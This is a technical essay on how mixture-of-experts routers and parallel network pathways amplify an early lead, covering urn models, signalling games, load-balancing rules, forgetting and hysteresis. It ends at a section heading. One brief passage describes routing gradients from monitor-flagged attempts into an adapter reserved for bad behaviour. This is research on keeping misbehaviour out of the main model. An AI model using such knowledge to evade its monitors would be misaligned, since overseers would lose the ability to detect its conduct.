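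When subtypes end up in different modules, a total count is misleading. In the split at p = 0.1, A processes half of all Spanish stories, just as it would if every subtype were divided equally, but it processes almost all the fairy tales and almost none of the detective stories, which go to B. With A switched off, the network would appear to have lost its Spanish when tested on fairy tales, but to have kept nearly all of it when tested on detective stories. Both the routing counts and the ablation results therefore have to be broken down by subtype, including subtypes that the labels never covered.

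### When only success strengthens a module

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) studies urns that, unlike those above, change only after a success. In its two-player game, nature picks state 1 or 2 with equal probability. The sender sees the state and chooses signal A or B by drawing a ball from an urn kept for that state. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or 2 by drawing a ball from an urn kept for that signal. Each player adds a ball of the colour they drew to the urn it came from only if the act matches the state.

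By analogy, the states are kinds of input, the signals are modules, and the sender is the router. The receiver's urn for a signal represents what that module has learned to do. Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the success rate tends to 1 and each state ends up with its own signal. If every urn starts with one ball of each colour, the two possible pairings are equally likely. Other starting contents change these odds, but one of the two pairings still emerges.

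Each player's feedback is linear, which in a single urn would leave a random split, but here a success requires two draws to agree. Suppose 60 per cent of the balls for kind 1 are A, 60 per cent of those for kind 2 are B, and the modules' own urns have matching proportions. An input of kind 1 succeeds through A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and through B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A therefore gets 69 per cent of the successes on kind 1, the same share as in a single urn with β = 2.

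A module's lead on one kind of input can now reduce its share of the other. Suppose kind 1 has 8 balls for module A and 2 for module B, and kind 2 has 5 for each. Module A's urn then holds 8 balls for act 1 and 5 for act 2, while module B's holds 2 and 5. The router is equally likely to send an input of kind 2 to either module, but A responds correctly with probability 5/13 and B with probability 5/7. As a result, only 35 per cent of the successes on kind 2 strengthen A. In the interacting urns, the same lead on kind 1 would have helped A with kind 2.

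The reason is that the game requires a different response to each kind of input, and the receiver cannot observe which kind it is dealing with. A module in a network receives the input itself, so it can respond differently to fairy tales and detective stories, and much of what it learns from one may also help with the other. The game is therefore a better model of two kinds of input that conflict within a module than of two closely related kinds.

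The game also has states in which the signal carries no information. For example, if the sender picks A 80 per cent of the time for both kinds, A's successes are divided equally between the two acts, and half of all attempts fail. The average movement of the urns does not lead away from such a state, but Argiento and colleagues prove that the process cannot settle there, because random variation soon makes one module slightly better at one kind and feedback then enlarges the difference.

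This result depends on the two kinds being equally common. In simulations with unequal frequencies, Argiento and colleagues found that the receiver could end up ignoring the signal and always choosing the act that suits the more common state. If that state came up 90 per cent of the time, the receiver would succeed 90 per cent of the time, and no module would ever handle the rarer kind correctly.

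### More than two kinds

Argiento and colleagues ran simulations with three states, three signals and three acts. Some reached a one-to-one code, while others stayed partly pooled. The urns change so slowly that the researchers could not tell whether the pooling was permanent.

In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) analysed games with any number of states and signals, equally common states, and one act for each state. They proved that the expected success rate never falls on average and always converges, though not necessarily to the best possible value. In the patterns that can last, a signal may serve several states (a bottleneck), or a state may use several signals (synonyms), but no link between a state and a signal can be part of both. Every pattern that meets this condition and leaves no state or signal unused has a positive probability of emerging.

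With three kinds and three modules, 15 patterns qualify. Six are one-to-one. In the other nine, two kinds share one module while the third kind has the remaining two modules. Suppose kinds 1 and 2 share A. A cannot distinguish them, so half the inputs of those two kinds fail on average, and the overall success rate is two thirds. Kind 3 succeeds through either B or C, so its division between them has no tendency to move in either direction and behaves like Pólya's urn.

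This pattern is stable even though it wastes a module. Every input would succeed if B took over kind 2 and left kind 3 to C, but the links needed for this have stopped gaining balls. Hu and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, links outside the final pattern succeed only finitely often. A module seeded with kind 1 can therefore keep kind 2 permanently while mishandling half of the shared inputs.

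## How does a trained router reinforce its own choices?

In an urn or a signalling game, a fixed rule adds the balls, but in a trained gate any reinforcement has to come from the gradient updates that adjust the gate and its experts together. Shazeer and colleagues noticed in 2017 that a gate reinforces its own choices, and Ahrac and colleagues have since traced much of this effect through the gradient formulas, one token at a time.

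### One turn of the loop

A token reaches the layer as a vector x, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The gate's weights for expert i form a second vector, rᵢ, with the same number of entries. The expert's score is their inner product, zᵢ = rᵢ · x, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If the lengths of the two arrows are fixed, the score is highest when they point the same way.

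The layer multiplies expert i's output by its routing weight pᵢ and sums the results over the experts. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to expert i's output is pᵢG, so the routing weight scales everything the expert learns from the token. Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.75 and expert B has 0.25, the correct output is 1, and the experts output 0.8 and 0.4. The layer outputs 0.7, so with half the squared error as the loss, G is −0.3. The gradient is −0.225 for A's output and −0.075 for B's. Other things being equal, A moves towards the correct output three times as fast as B, although B is further from it.

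The gate's scores change too. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives the gradient for a selected expert:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i\Big(m_i - \sum_{j} p_j m_j\Big), \qquad m_i = G \cdot E_i(x)$$

Here mᵢ is the rate at which the loss would rise if the layer used more of expert i's output, and the sum runs over the selected experts. In the example, m is −0.24 for A and −0.12 for B, and the weighted average is −0.21. The gradient is −0.0225 for A's score and +0.0225 for B's, so the update raises A's score and lowers B's.

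Unlike a draw from an urn, selection alone does not reinforce an expert. These gradients always add up to zero, so a selected expert's score rises only if the expert helps more than the weighted average of those selected with it. If B's output were 1.2, both experts would be equally far from the right answer, but B's score would rise despite A's larger weight, because the layer's output of 0.9 would be too low and B would be pulling it up. If the gate selects only one expert, pᵢ is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the gate needs another training signal, such as one from softmax weights computed over all the experts.

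Because zᵢ is the inner product of rᵢ and x, the gradient for rᵢ is a number times x. Each neuron in the expert also starts by taking the inner product of x with its own list of weights, w, so the gradient for w is a number times x too. Ahrac and colleagues call this shared direction geometric coupling. Each token that an expert processes pushes the expert's input weights and the gate's weights for that expert along the same line, though by different amounts and not always with the same sign.

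Now let another token x′ arrive. If the learning rate is ε and the neuron's gradient was δx, the update has changed two quantities:

$$\Delta z_i' = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,(x \cdot x'), \qquad \Delta (w \cdot x') = -\varepsilon\,\delta\,(x \cdot x')$$

Both contain the factor x · x′. If training on the first token raised A's score for that token, it also raised A's score for every token pointing in a similar direction and left it unchanged for tokens at right angles. The similar tokens are now more likely to go to A, which then also learns from them. An expert that the gate didn't select gets no such update from the prediction error.

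Which inputs count as similar depends on the network's internal representation. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove a bound on how far the scores of two tokens can differ when their representations are close, and they confirm the pattern in five pretrained models. Quite different tokens can also get similar scores, and in deeper layers, they find that texts from unrelated domains sometimes use nearly the same experts. A lead on Spanish fairy tales should therefore carry over to Spanish detective stories in layers where the two have similar representations, and in some layers it may carry over to English stories too.

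Two proofs support the idea that the gate follows differences among the experts. Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, analysed a student network that learns to imitate a teacher network of the same design, training its gate and experts together. Each teacher expert ends up with exactly one matching student expert, provided the student has enough spare experts that one starts out well enough aligned with each teacher expert. The unused student experts stay nearly at right angles to all the teacher experts. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) considers a gate that initially gives two experts equal weight. Once the experts differ along the line that truly divides the inputs, this balance is unstable, and at least one direction in which the gate can drift away from it is correlated with that line. The result covers only the first departure from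 balance.

### Signs of the loop in trained models

If the router's weights and the expert's weights have accumulated the same tokens, then a token with a high router score should also produce large inner products inside the expert. Ahrac and colleagues tested this on OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B. They gave each model the titles of 1,000 Wikipedia articles and recorded, at the last token of each title, the selected experts' scores and the overall size of those experts' first inner products. Experts in these models compute two sets of first inner products, the gate and up projections (this "gate" is part of the expert, not the router). In all three models, higher scores went with larger inner products in both projections.

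A comparison of selected with unselected experts on the same tokens gave a less uniform result. The table shows how much stronger the selected experts' reactions were, in standard deviations, and in how many layers the difference was positive:

| Model | Gate projection | Up projection |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 (16 of 16 layers) | +0.29 (16 of 16) |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.17 (48 of 48) | −0.01 (13 of 48) |
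| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 (22 of 40) | +0.28 (39 of 40) |

The effect is clear in only one projection in each of the two larger models. A strong reaction does not guarantee a good prediction, so these figures are evidence about the coupling of the weights, not about whether the gate picks the best expert.

The coupling forms early and then weakens. In OLMoE, the correlation between score and reaction was present at the first checkpoint examined, after 5,000 training steps. It declined after 20,000 steps but stayed positive up to the last checkpoint, at 1.22 million steps. In a model that Ahrac and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation rose early and then partly fell, but it stayed higher than when they paired each expert with the gate weights of another expert chosen at random.

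Li, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*, measured the weights directly in seven training runs of an eight-layer model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The average similarity between an expert's gate projection and the router's weights for that expert peaked at 0.2 to 0.4 within the first few hundred steps. It later shrank, and in one of the two layers they plotted it turned negative in every run. A feedback loop that kept strengthening would not produce this decline, so the coupling seems strongest while the experts are first dividing up the inputs.

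To test whether experts use the direction that the router reads, Ahrac and colleagues deleted the component along that direction from each selected expert's input. They did this in one layer of OLMoE at a time, leaving the selection and routing weights unchanged. For comparison, they deleted components along 32 other directions derived from the expert's own weights, all at right angles to the router direction. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median comparison direction did. In the twelfth layer, for example, the increase was 0.089 nats, against a median of 0.0016. In the remaining layer, the thirteenth, the loss fell slightly. The router direction was among the five most damaging to remove in 14 layers, but it was the most damaging in only one. The experts therefore use the information that selected them, but in most layers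 they depend more on some other direction.

### Two load-balancing rules

Developers rarely leave the loop to run freely, because it can end in routing collapse. The older remedy is the load-balancing loss, also called the auxiliary loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

The penalty is N Σ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of a batch's assignments that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average softmax weight over the batch, with the softmax computed over all the experts. If two experts have shares of 0.75 and 0.25 for both f and P, the penalty is 2 × (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 1.25, and it falls to 1 when they share equally. Since Pᵢ depends on every expert's score, each token now pushes the gate's weights for every expert along the token's input vector x, including the weights for experts that never processed it.

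The newer remedy, from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), leaves the gradients alone. It adds to each score a bias bᵢ and adjusts the bias after each step:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + b_i, \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i + s\,\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(\frac{1}{N} - f_i\Big)$$

The small constant s sets how fast the bias changes. The bias falls slightly for an expert with more than an equal share and rises slightly for one with less. The bias affects which experts the gate selects but not the weights on their outputs, and it sends no balancing gradient to the gate.

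Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of a billion parameters from the same starting point, one with each rule. Both had nine layers of 64 experts, with six selected per token, and trained on about 50 billion tokens. Afterwards the researchers computed the average cosine similarity between the gate's weights for different experts:

| Layer | Auxiliary loss | Bias rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.32 |
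| Fifth | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Ninth | 0.57 | 0.13 |

With the auxiliary loss, the router directions were nearly three times as similar to one another as without it. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the loss breaks the coupling because every token then updates every router direction, instead of only the directions of the experts that processed it.

The gradient formula supports that mechanism, but the cosines are weaker evidence for the damage. The first model also had a second penalty, on large scores, which could account for part of the gap. More importantly, adding the same component to all the router directions raises every score by the same amount, which changes neither the softmax output nor the top-k selection, as Wang and colleagues note in their own analysis of load balancing. The gate becomes less able to distinguish experts only if the parts of its weights that differ between experts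 have shrunk, and a cosine cannot separate this from growth in the common part. The two models predicted almost equally well, with perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on the training data of 15.09 with the auxiliary loss and 15.01 with the bias rule.

Both rules affect a seeded module more directly through its total load. If A takes the Spanish stories and B takes an equal number of English ones, the load is even and neither rule interferes. But if only a tenth of the stories were Spanish, A would be underused, and either rule would push English stories into it until the loads were closer.

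### A router that only remembers

Coupling suggests that much of what a gate learns is a summary of the tokens it has already sent to each expert. Ahrac and colleagues built a router that is nothing else. Each expert has a centroid cᵢ, a running average of the representations routed to it, and a token goes to the experts with the highest values of

$$s_i(x) = \frac{c_i \cdot x}{\lVert c_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert} + b_i, \qquad c_i \leftarrow 0.99\,c_i + 0.01\,\bar x_i$$

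where x̄ᵢ is the average of the tokens that expert i has just received and bᵢ follows the bias rule above. This router has no trained weights and receives no gradient.

Trained in the same billion-parameter set-up, it reached a perplexity of 15.40, which is 2.6 per cent worse than the learned gate with the bias rule. It spread the load more evenly than any of the three learned gates in the comparison. Averaged over the layers, its busiest expert exceeded the average load by 3.7 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent with the bias rule and 52.6 per cent with the auxiliary loss. Its predictions fell furthest behind on rare tokens and on tokens at the border between experts, which an average represents poorly.

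The centroid router works almost the same way as the urn. It sends a token to the expert whose earlier tokens it most resembles, whether or not the expert predicted them well. This rule nearly matches a trained gate, which suggests that rewarding good predictions adds fairly little to routing, at least in the single configuration that Ahrac and colleagues tried. Unlike an urn, the router has a short memory. After 100 updates, the tokens that made up a centroid keep only about 37 per cent of their weight in it.

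### Reinforcement against forgetting

The effect of forgetting on a lead is easiest to follow in a model with two experts and no inputs to tell apart. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, gives experts A and B one score each. The router chooses between them with softmax probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_A/T} + e^{z_B/T}}$$

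where a low temperature T makes the choice more sensitive to the scores. After each choice, both scores change:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,\big(a\,[i \text{ selected}] - \gamma z_i + b_i\big)$$

The bracket is 1 for the selected expert and 0 for the other. The parameter a is the reinforcement for being selected, the forgetting rate γ pulls each score back towards zero, bᵢ is a constant outside push, and η is a small step size.

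When η is small, random choices average out, and each score moves at the rate apᵢ − γzᵢ + bᵢ. Subtracting B's equation from A's leaves a single equation for the score difference y = z_A − z_B. Since p_A − p_B equals tanh(y/2T), it reads

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h, \qquad h = b_A - b_B$$

The tanh curve runs from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends, so reinforcement can never exceed a, while the effect of forgetting keeps growing with the lead.

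With no outside bias (h = 0), equal scores are an equilibrium. Near it, tanh(y/2T) is roughly y/2T, so a small lead y changes at the rate (a/2T − γ)y. The lead dies out if a is below 2γT. If a is above 2γT, the lead grows until forgetting balances reinforcement.

All three outcomes of the Spanish example occur in this model. Let γ and T be 1, so that the threshold is a = 2, and let A start with three quarters of the stories, which corresponds to y = 1.10. If a is 1.5, A's share falls back to one half. If a is about 2.2, it stays at three quarters. If a is 4, it rises until y is 3.83 and A gets 98 per cent of the stories. In the second case, the final share doesn't depend on the size of the seed, because any starting share above one half would end up at three quarters. In Pólya's urn, a steady share of three quarters would depend on the early draws.

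For N equal experts, Kiselev finds that the balanced state becomes unstable at a = NγT. Above this threshold, small random differences can grow into a lead, but a seeded lead can sustain itself at a much lower a. With 64 experts and γ = T = 1, balance is stable up to a = 64. Yet solving the equations for a = 10 shows that if one expert starts with more than about 37 per cent of the inputs and the other 63 share the rest equally, its share grows to over 99 per cent. If it starts with less, it falls back to an equal share. In a layer of many experts, seeding may therefore make one expert dominant where small random differences never would.

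### Seeding against a contrary bias

Now suppose that B suits Spanish better, or that something else favours B, so that h is negative. The resting points are where the curve a tanh(y/2T) + h crosses the line γy. When a is above the threshold and h is small, there are three crossings. The outer two are stable, one with A ahead and one with B ahead, and the middle one is the tipping point between them. As h becomes more negative, the curve moves down until the upper crossing meets the middle one and both vanish. This is called a fold, and a second one occurs for biases in A's favour.

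At a fold the curve and the line touch, so their slopes are equal. If q stands for y/2T, equal slopes mean cosh²q = a/(2γT), and substituting this into the condition for a resting point gives the critical bias:

$$H = 2\gamma T\,(\sinh q \cosh q - q)$$

For a = 4 and γ = T = 1, cosh q is √2, sinh q is 1 and q is 0.881, so H is 2 × (1.414 − 0.881), or about 1.07. As a bias against A grows slowly towards this value, A's share falls from 98 to 85 per cent. Just beyond it, A's share drops to less than 1 per cent. Removing the bias doesn't restore A's lead, because B's lead now sustains itself and B keeps 98 per cent. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Only a bias of more than 1.07 in A's favour would reverse the switch.

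Below the critical value, the seed has to start on the right side of the tipping point. Solving the equation for a = 4 gives:

| Bias against A | Share that the seed must exceed | Share A then settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 94% |
| 1 | 79% | 90% |
| Above 1.07 | no seed survives | – |

With a bias of 0.5 in favour of B, an initial share of 60 per cent shrinks to almost nothing as B takes over, while one of 65 per cent grows to 96 per cent. The initial share of 75 per cent in the Spanish example would survive any bias up to about 0.90.

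Kiselev also simulated the original random rule, using batches of inputs instead of single choices. Slow sweeps of h at a = 4 produced the expected hysteresis loop, in which the load at a given bias depended on the direction of the sweep. He then added load balancing as a penalty of strength ρ on any load above one half. This replaces a with a − ρ in the equation, so the hysteresis should disappear once a − ρ is at most 2γT. In the simulations, the loop did become small near that point. With a = 4 and γ = T = 1, the condition is that ρ is at least 2.

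Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026), in *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, used a large-scale counterpart of h, biasing the routing towards chosen experts for each language throughout training. Disabling the four experts favoured for Swahili raised the loss on Swahili by 107.1 per cent. In a model without the bias, disabling the four experts that Swahili used most raised it by 9.3 per cent. Most of the benefit to Swahili remained when they switched the bias off after training.

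### Small trained networks

Kiselev's equation doesn't include experts that learn or inputs that differ, so he also trained three small networks. In the first, two experts that could each fit only a straight line had to learn a curve made of two nearly straight pieces. The router's choice depended on the input and an outside bias h. With a moderate bias, the router sent each piece to its own expert, but with a large bias it sent everything to one expert and the error rose.

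The second network had the same task but selected only one expert for each input, and the load saturated quickly as the bias grew. At h = 2, a weak balancing penalty changed almost nothing, but a penalty above a certain strength restored the use of both experts and lowered the error. The third network classified small images of handwritten digits, again selecting one expert for each. Bias made the load more uneven and reduced accuracy, and balancing largely prevented both. Kiselev had to keep these experts small because a large enough expert could solve the whole task alone, and collapse would then hardly affect accuracy.

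These networks confirm that a biased router can collapse and that balancing can prevent it. They do not test the fold formula, as Kiselev notes of the network with outright selection. That network also had regions in which an expert that had fallen out of use was much harder to bring back than the smooth equation implies. All three experiments tracked the load over the whole stream of inputs, so they concern routing collapse more than the capture of one behaviour among several. Kiselev also does not estimate a, γ or T for a large language model, and without those estimates we cannot tell whether a given model lies above or below the threshold.

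The assumption of constant reinforcement is doubtful too. In Kiselev's rule every selection is reinforced by the same amount, a, whereas the gradient formula multiplies everything by G, which shrinks as the predictions improve. Xu and colleagues prove that when experts learn freely towards one common target under squared error, the scores settle at finite values, so every expert keeps some routing weight. The router may still stay concentrated on a few experts for a long time if experts learn slowly. This result depends on the loss. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analysed the same kind of softmax blend as a model of attention. They found that under the logistic loss, where the error never quite reaches zero, the component that starts out best keeps its lead and its weight tends to 1. They attribute this to training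 the scores and components together, not to softmax alone.

### What forgetting changes

If γ is zero and there is no outside bias, a score counts past selections, and the choice probabilities grow exponentially with the count. Kiselev's rule is then an urn with exponential feedback, in which one colour is certain to gain a monopoly however small the reinforcement. Forgetting raises the threshold from zero to 2γT. It also keeps the scores bounded, so the weaker expert always has some chance of being chosen, about 2 per cent in the example with a = 4. In the random version of the model, a long enough run of luck could still put it ahead.

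In an urn, a pause doesn't change the leader's share, because no balls leave. Under Kiselev's rule, with γ = 1 and the step size of 0.002 that he used in one simulation, a past selection loses 63 per cent of its effect in 500 updates. Suppose A has reached 98 per cent of the Spanish stories, and then none arrive for 2,000 updates while the scores keep decaying. A's lead in score shrinks from 3.83 to 0.07, and its share falls to 52 per cent. When the Spanish stories return, a bias of only 0.1 towards B is enough to send them to B. Weight decay is a partial counterpart in real training, because it shrinks parameters even when their gradient is zero.

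## When does gradient descent enlarge a module's lead?

A trained gate reinforces a module by sending it more inputs. Under a label rule, modules A and B both process every unlabelled Spanish story, so any advantage A has must come from the size of its gradients.

### Two pathways with a shared error

The simplest case has two parallel pathways, each a chain of L weights multiplied together. Suppose the weights within a pathway all equal w, so the pathway contributes c = w^L to the output. The correct output is 1, the error e is 1 − c_A − c_B, and the loss is half the squared error.

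If one weight in a chain rises slightly, the output rises by that amount times the product of the other weights, w^(L−1). With small steps, each weight therefore grows at the rate w^(L−1)e. All L weights grow together, and each affects the contribution through the same factor w^(L−1), so

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = L \cdot w^{L-1} \cdot w^{L-1} e = L\,c^{\,2-2/L}\,e$$

The two pathways share L and e, so their growth rates differ only in the factor c^(2−2/L). This growth rule matches the urn's, with a feedback exponent of 2 − 2/L. The exponent is 0 for one weight, 1 for two and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as the chain gets longer. Unlike an urn, the pathways stop growing when the error reaches zero, so the lead stops changing.

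Suppose A starts with a contribution of 0.008 and B with 0.001, which gives A 89 per cent of the total. With one weight per pathway, A and B grow equally fast. Their difference stays at 0.007 while their sum rises to 1, so A ends with about 50 per cent. With two weights, A grows eight times as fast as B because it is eight times as large, so its share stays at 89 per cent. These shares are original calculations from the rule, not measurements of trained networks.

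With three weights in each pathway, all 0.2 in A and all 0.1 in B, A's contribution at first grows 16 times as fast as B's. 1/w falls at the same rate in both pathways, so by the time it has fallen from 5 to about 1 in A, it has fallen from 10 to about 6 in B. B's contribution is then (1/6)³, or about 0.005, and A's share is 99.5 per cent. B has still grown almost fivefold, so A does not have a monopoly in the sense used for the urn.

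Gradient descent amplifies a seed most when both modules are still weak, because more remains to be learned. If A and B start at 0.08 and 0.01, A's share at three weights rises from 89 to 97 per cent. If they start at 0.64 and 0.08, it rises only to 91 per cent, because most of the error has already gone. In the Spanish example, if A learns nearly everything from the 200 labelled stories, its lead will be safe, but the 800 unlabelled ones will add little to it.

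### Penalties on large weights

Weight decay often takes the form of a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A chain with contribution c has a squared sum of L·c^(2/L), so the penalty depends on how the pathways divide a total contribution of 1:

| Weights per pathway | Squared sum, all in A | Squared sum, equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.66 |

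The penalty favours spreading at one weight, is neutral at two and favours concentration at three or more, the same dividing line as in the growth rule. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for networks in which each parameter is a product of D factors. Penalising the squares of the factors has the same minima as penalising the absolute value of the product raised to the power 2/D. When D is three or more, this penalty pushes small values towards zero harder than the standard sparsity penalty (the sum of absolute values) does.

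The penalty can also change the lead after it would otherwise have frozen. A penalty of strength λ shrinks each weight at the rate λw, which lowers both contributions by the same percentage and so doesn't change their shares. But the shrinkage also reopens a small error, which pushes both pathways' weights back up. With three weights per pathway, A's weight settles where w_A·e = λ. B's weight is smaller, so the error increases it more slowly than the penalty reduces it, and it shrinks to zero. With one weight per pathway, the combined effect of the error and the penalty slowly removes A's lead.

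This drift takes time on the order of 1/λ, so a weak penalty may have little effect before training ends. A strong penalty can determine from the start which module's weights grow. In the three-weight example, if λ is 0.15, A's weights grow from 0.2 while B's shrink from 0.1.

### Optimisers that equalise the steps

Adam, a standard optimiser for large networks, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. If the gradients are steady, the steps are about the same size whether the gradients are large or small. In the three-weight example, each of A's weights starts with a gradient four times as large as each of B's, but Adam's division makes their steps about equal.

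With equal steps, the rate at which a contribution grows is proportional to c^(1−1/L), so the feedback exponent is below 1 at every depth. The same starting contributions, 0.008 and 0.001, then lead to quite different final shares for A:

| Weights per pathway | Gradient descent | Equal-sized steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 89% | 54% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 64% |

A still leads, but its share always falls from the initial 89 per cent. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) analyse networks of this kind under sign descent, a proxy for Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. They too find a lower growth exponent than under gradient descent, and they show that AdamW's weight decay, which acts separately from the normalised step, needs greater depth to produce sparse solutions. In the two-pathway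 example, this kind of decay with equal steps would gradually even out the weights at any depth.

Experiments on other kinds of competition fit this pattern. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that models trained with ordinary gradient descent tend to settle on simple features of the data, while models trained with Adam also learn richer ones. These experiments involve competition between features rather than modules, so they only indirectly support the claim that behaviour spreads across modules.

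Adam can also undo the routing itself. Ward and colleagues' method multiplies the gradient from a flagged attempt by 0 for one adapter and by 2 for the adapter reserved for bad behaviour. The doubling makes up for the half of the total gradient that the mask removes. Without it, training would reinforce flagged attempts less than other rewarded attempts, and the monitor would indirectly become part of the reward.

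Suppose half of all attempts are flagged and every attempt produces a gradient of 1. The reserved adapter then has an average gradient of 1.5, and the other adapter has 0.5. Ordinary Adam would divide 1.5 by 1.5 and 0.5 by 0.5, so both adapters would take equal steps. Ward and colleagues instead divide by the size the gradient would have if both coefficients were 1. That divisor is 1 for each adapter, so the reserved adapter's steps are three times as large as the other's.

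This correction restores the effect of the labels, but probably not the effect of a lead. Each adapter still has its own divisor in Adam, so if the reserved adapter has larger gradients on unflagged attempts because it is already strong, dividing by that number cancels the advantage.

### Networks with several pathways

Researchers have studied the same competition in linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by matrices. These networks compute linear functions of their input, but their learning dynamics are nonlinear. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) describes long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, much as in ordinary networks.

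*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) analyses networks whose parallel pathways receive the same input and add up their outputs. The paper splits the training data into independent patterns, each of which links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs and has a strength called its singular value. It shows that when layers are very wide, a single equation describes how each pathway learns a given pattern, and the pathways affect each other only through the error that remains in that pattern.

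In the limit of infinite width, all pathways start out identical and share every pattern equally. At finite width, random differences in the starting weights give one pathway a small lead, which deeper networks amplify more. Shi and colleagues simulated two pathways with layers of 1,000 units on a small data set of eight objects and their properties. With two weight matrices per pathway, the pathways shared the patterns roughly evenly. The split was already uneven with three and four matrices, and with seven, each of the strongest patterns was almost entirely in one pathway. They saw the same trend when they added a nonlinear function, either ReLU or Tanh.

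The winning pathway varied from run to run, and different patterns could go to different pathways. A behaviour made up of many patterns may therefore end up divided among modules, like the subtypes in the interacting urns.

The two-matrix result of Shi and colleagues seems inconsistent with the growth rule above, which predicts that an existing share should hold, because the two assume different starting weights. The rule assumes that every weight in a chain starts equally small. In their equations, the last layer starts near 0 and the earlier ones near 1, so the contribution at first grows at a rate that hardly depends on its size.

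Depth strongly amplifies a tiny lead only if the earlier layers also start small. With three layers, a target of 1 and the same starting contributions of 0.008 and 0.001, solving the paper's equations gives A a final share of 99.5 per cent when all the weights start small, but only 50.6 per cent when the earlier layers do not. With seven layers and a target of 10, A's share in the second case is still only about 54 per cent.

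Adapters often start with their last matrix at zero, so that adding them leaves the model's output unchanged at first. This is closer to the starting point Shi and colleagues use than to the simple chain's. A substantial seed still helps in their equations. With three layers, if seeding has brought A's contribution to 0.625 while B's is still zero, A takes about 72 per cent of the remaining learning, which counts as capture. In the simple chain, by contrast, a B with three weights of exactly zero would never start to learn.

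### Blocking one pathway early

The leads in these simulations arose at random. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, came closer to seeding by switching off learning in one of two pathways for a limited time. In a network with four layers per pathway, they blocked pathway B for the first 150 passes through the data. Pathway A learned every pattern, and B did not recover any of them afterwards. A block in the middle of training affected only the weaker patterns that neither pathway had yet learned, and a block from pass 750 to 900 had a negligible effect.

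Much of this result arises because A learned the patterns while B was blocked, leaving no error for B to correct when it could learn again. Patterns that both pathways had learned before a block stayed evenly divided, whereas a self-reinforcing lead would have changed the split. There is also some evidence of amplification, since a block of only 15 passes shifted more of the learning to A in deeper networks.

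In another run, they blocked B for the first 200 passes and permanently prevented A from learning one pattern. B later learned that pattern and no others. In the Spanish example, B would likewise learn whatever A could not get from the labelled stories, such as the vocabulary of crime if the stories were all fairy tales.

### Large steps can undo concentration

All the calculations for gradient descent so far assume very small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that larger ones can reverse the outcome. Near a solution, a step with learning rate η changes the contributions by ηΛe in total, where

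$$\Lambda = L\sum_h c_h^{\,2-2/L}$$

adds up the growth rates of all the pathways. The error after the step is therefore (1 − ηΛ)e. If ηΛ is above 2, the error changes sign and becomes larger, so the network can't settle there.

With three weights per pathway and a total contribution of 1, Λ is 3 if one pathway contributes everything and about 2.38 if two pathways contribute equally. A learning rate between 0.67 and 0.84 rules out the first arrangement but allows the second. Kim and Lee find that, in this range, the leading pathway first takes over, as it would with small steps. The error then starts to oscillate, and the contribution gradually shifts to the other pathway until the network is stable. At the lower end of the range, the shift stops before the two pathways contribute equally.

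The same exponent thus drives both phases, because a stronger pathway learns faster but also overshoots more easily. Kim and Lee found the same change from concentration to balance in a small Tanh network with three layers in each of two pathways. They point out that practical training often runs close to the stability limit, so a winner-takes-all result derived for tiny steps may not hold in a real run. They leave the case of experts selected by a trained gate for later work.

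A shorter pathway has an advantage from the start. Under the growth rule, a chain of three weights grows about six times as fast as a chain of seven when each contributes 0.001. With small steps the shorter pathway usually wins, so a seeded module with more layers than its rival could lose despite a head start. Kim and Lee show that large steps can partly offset this advantage too.

### When one pathway serves many tasks

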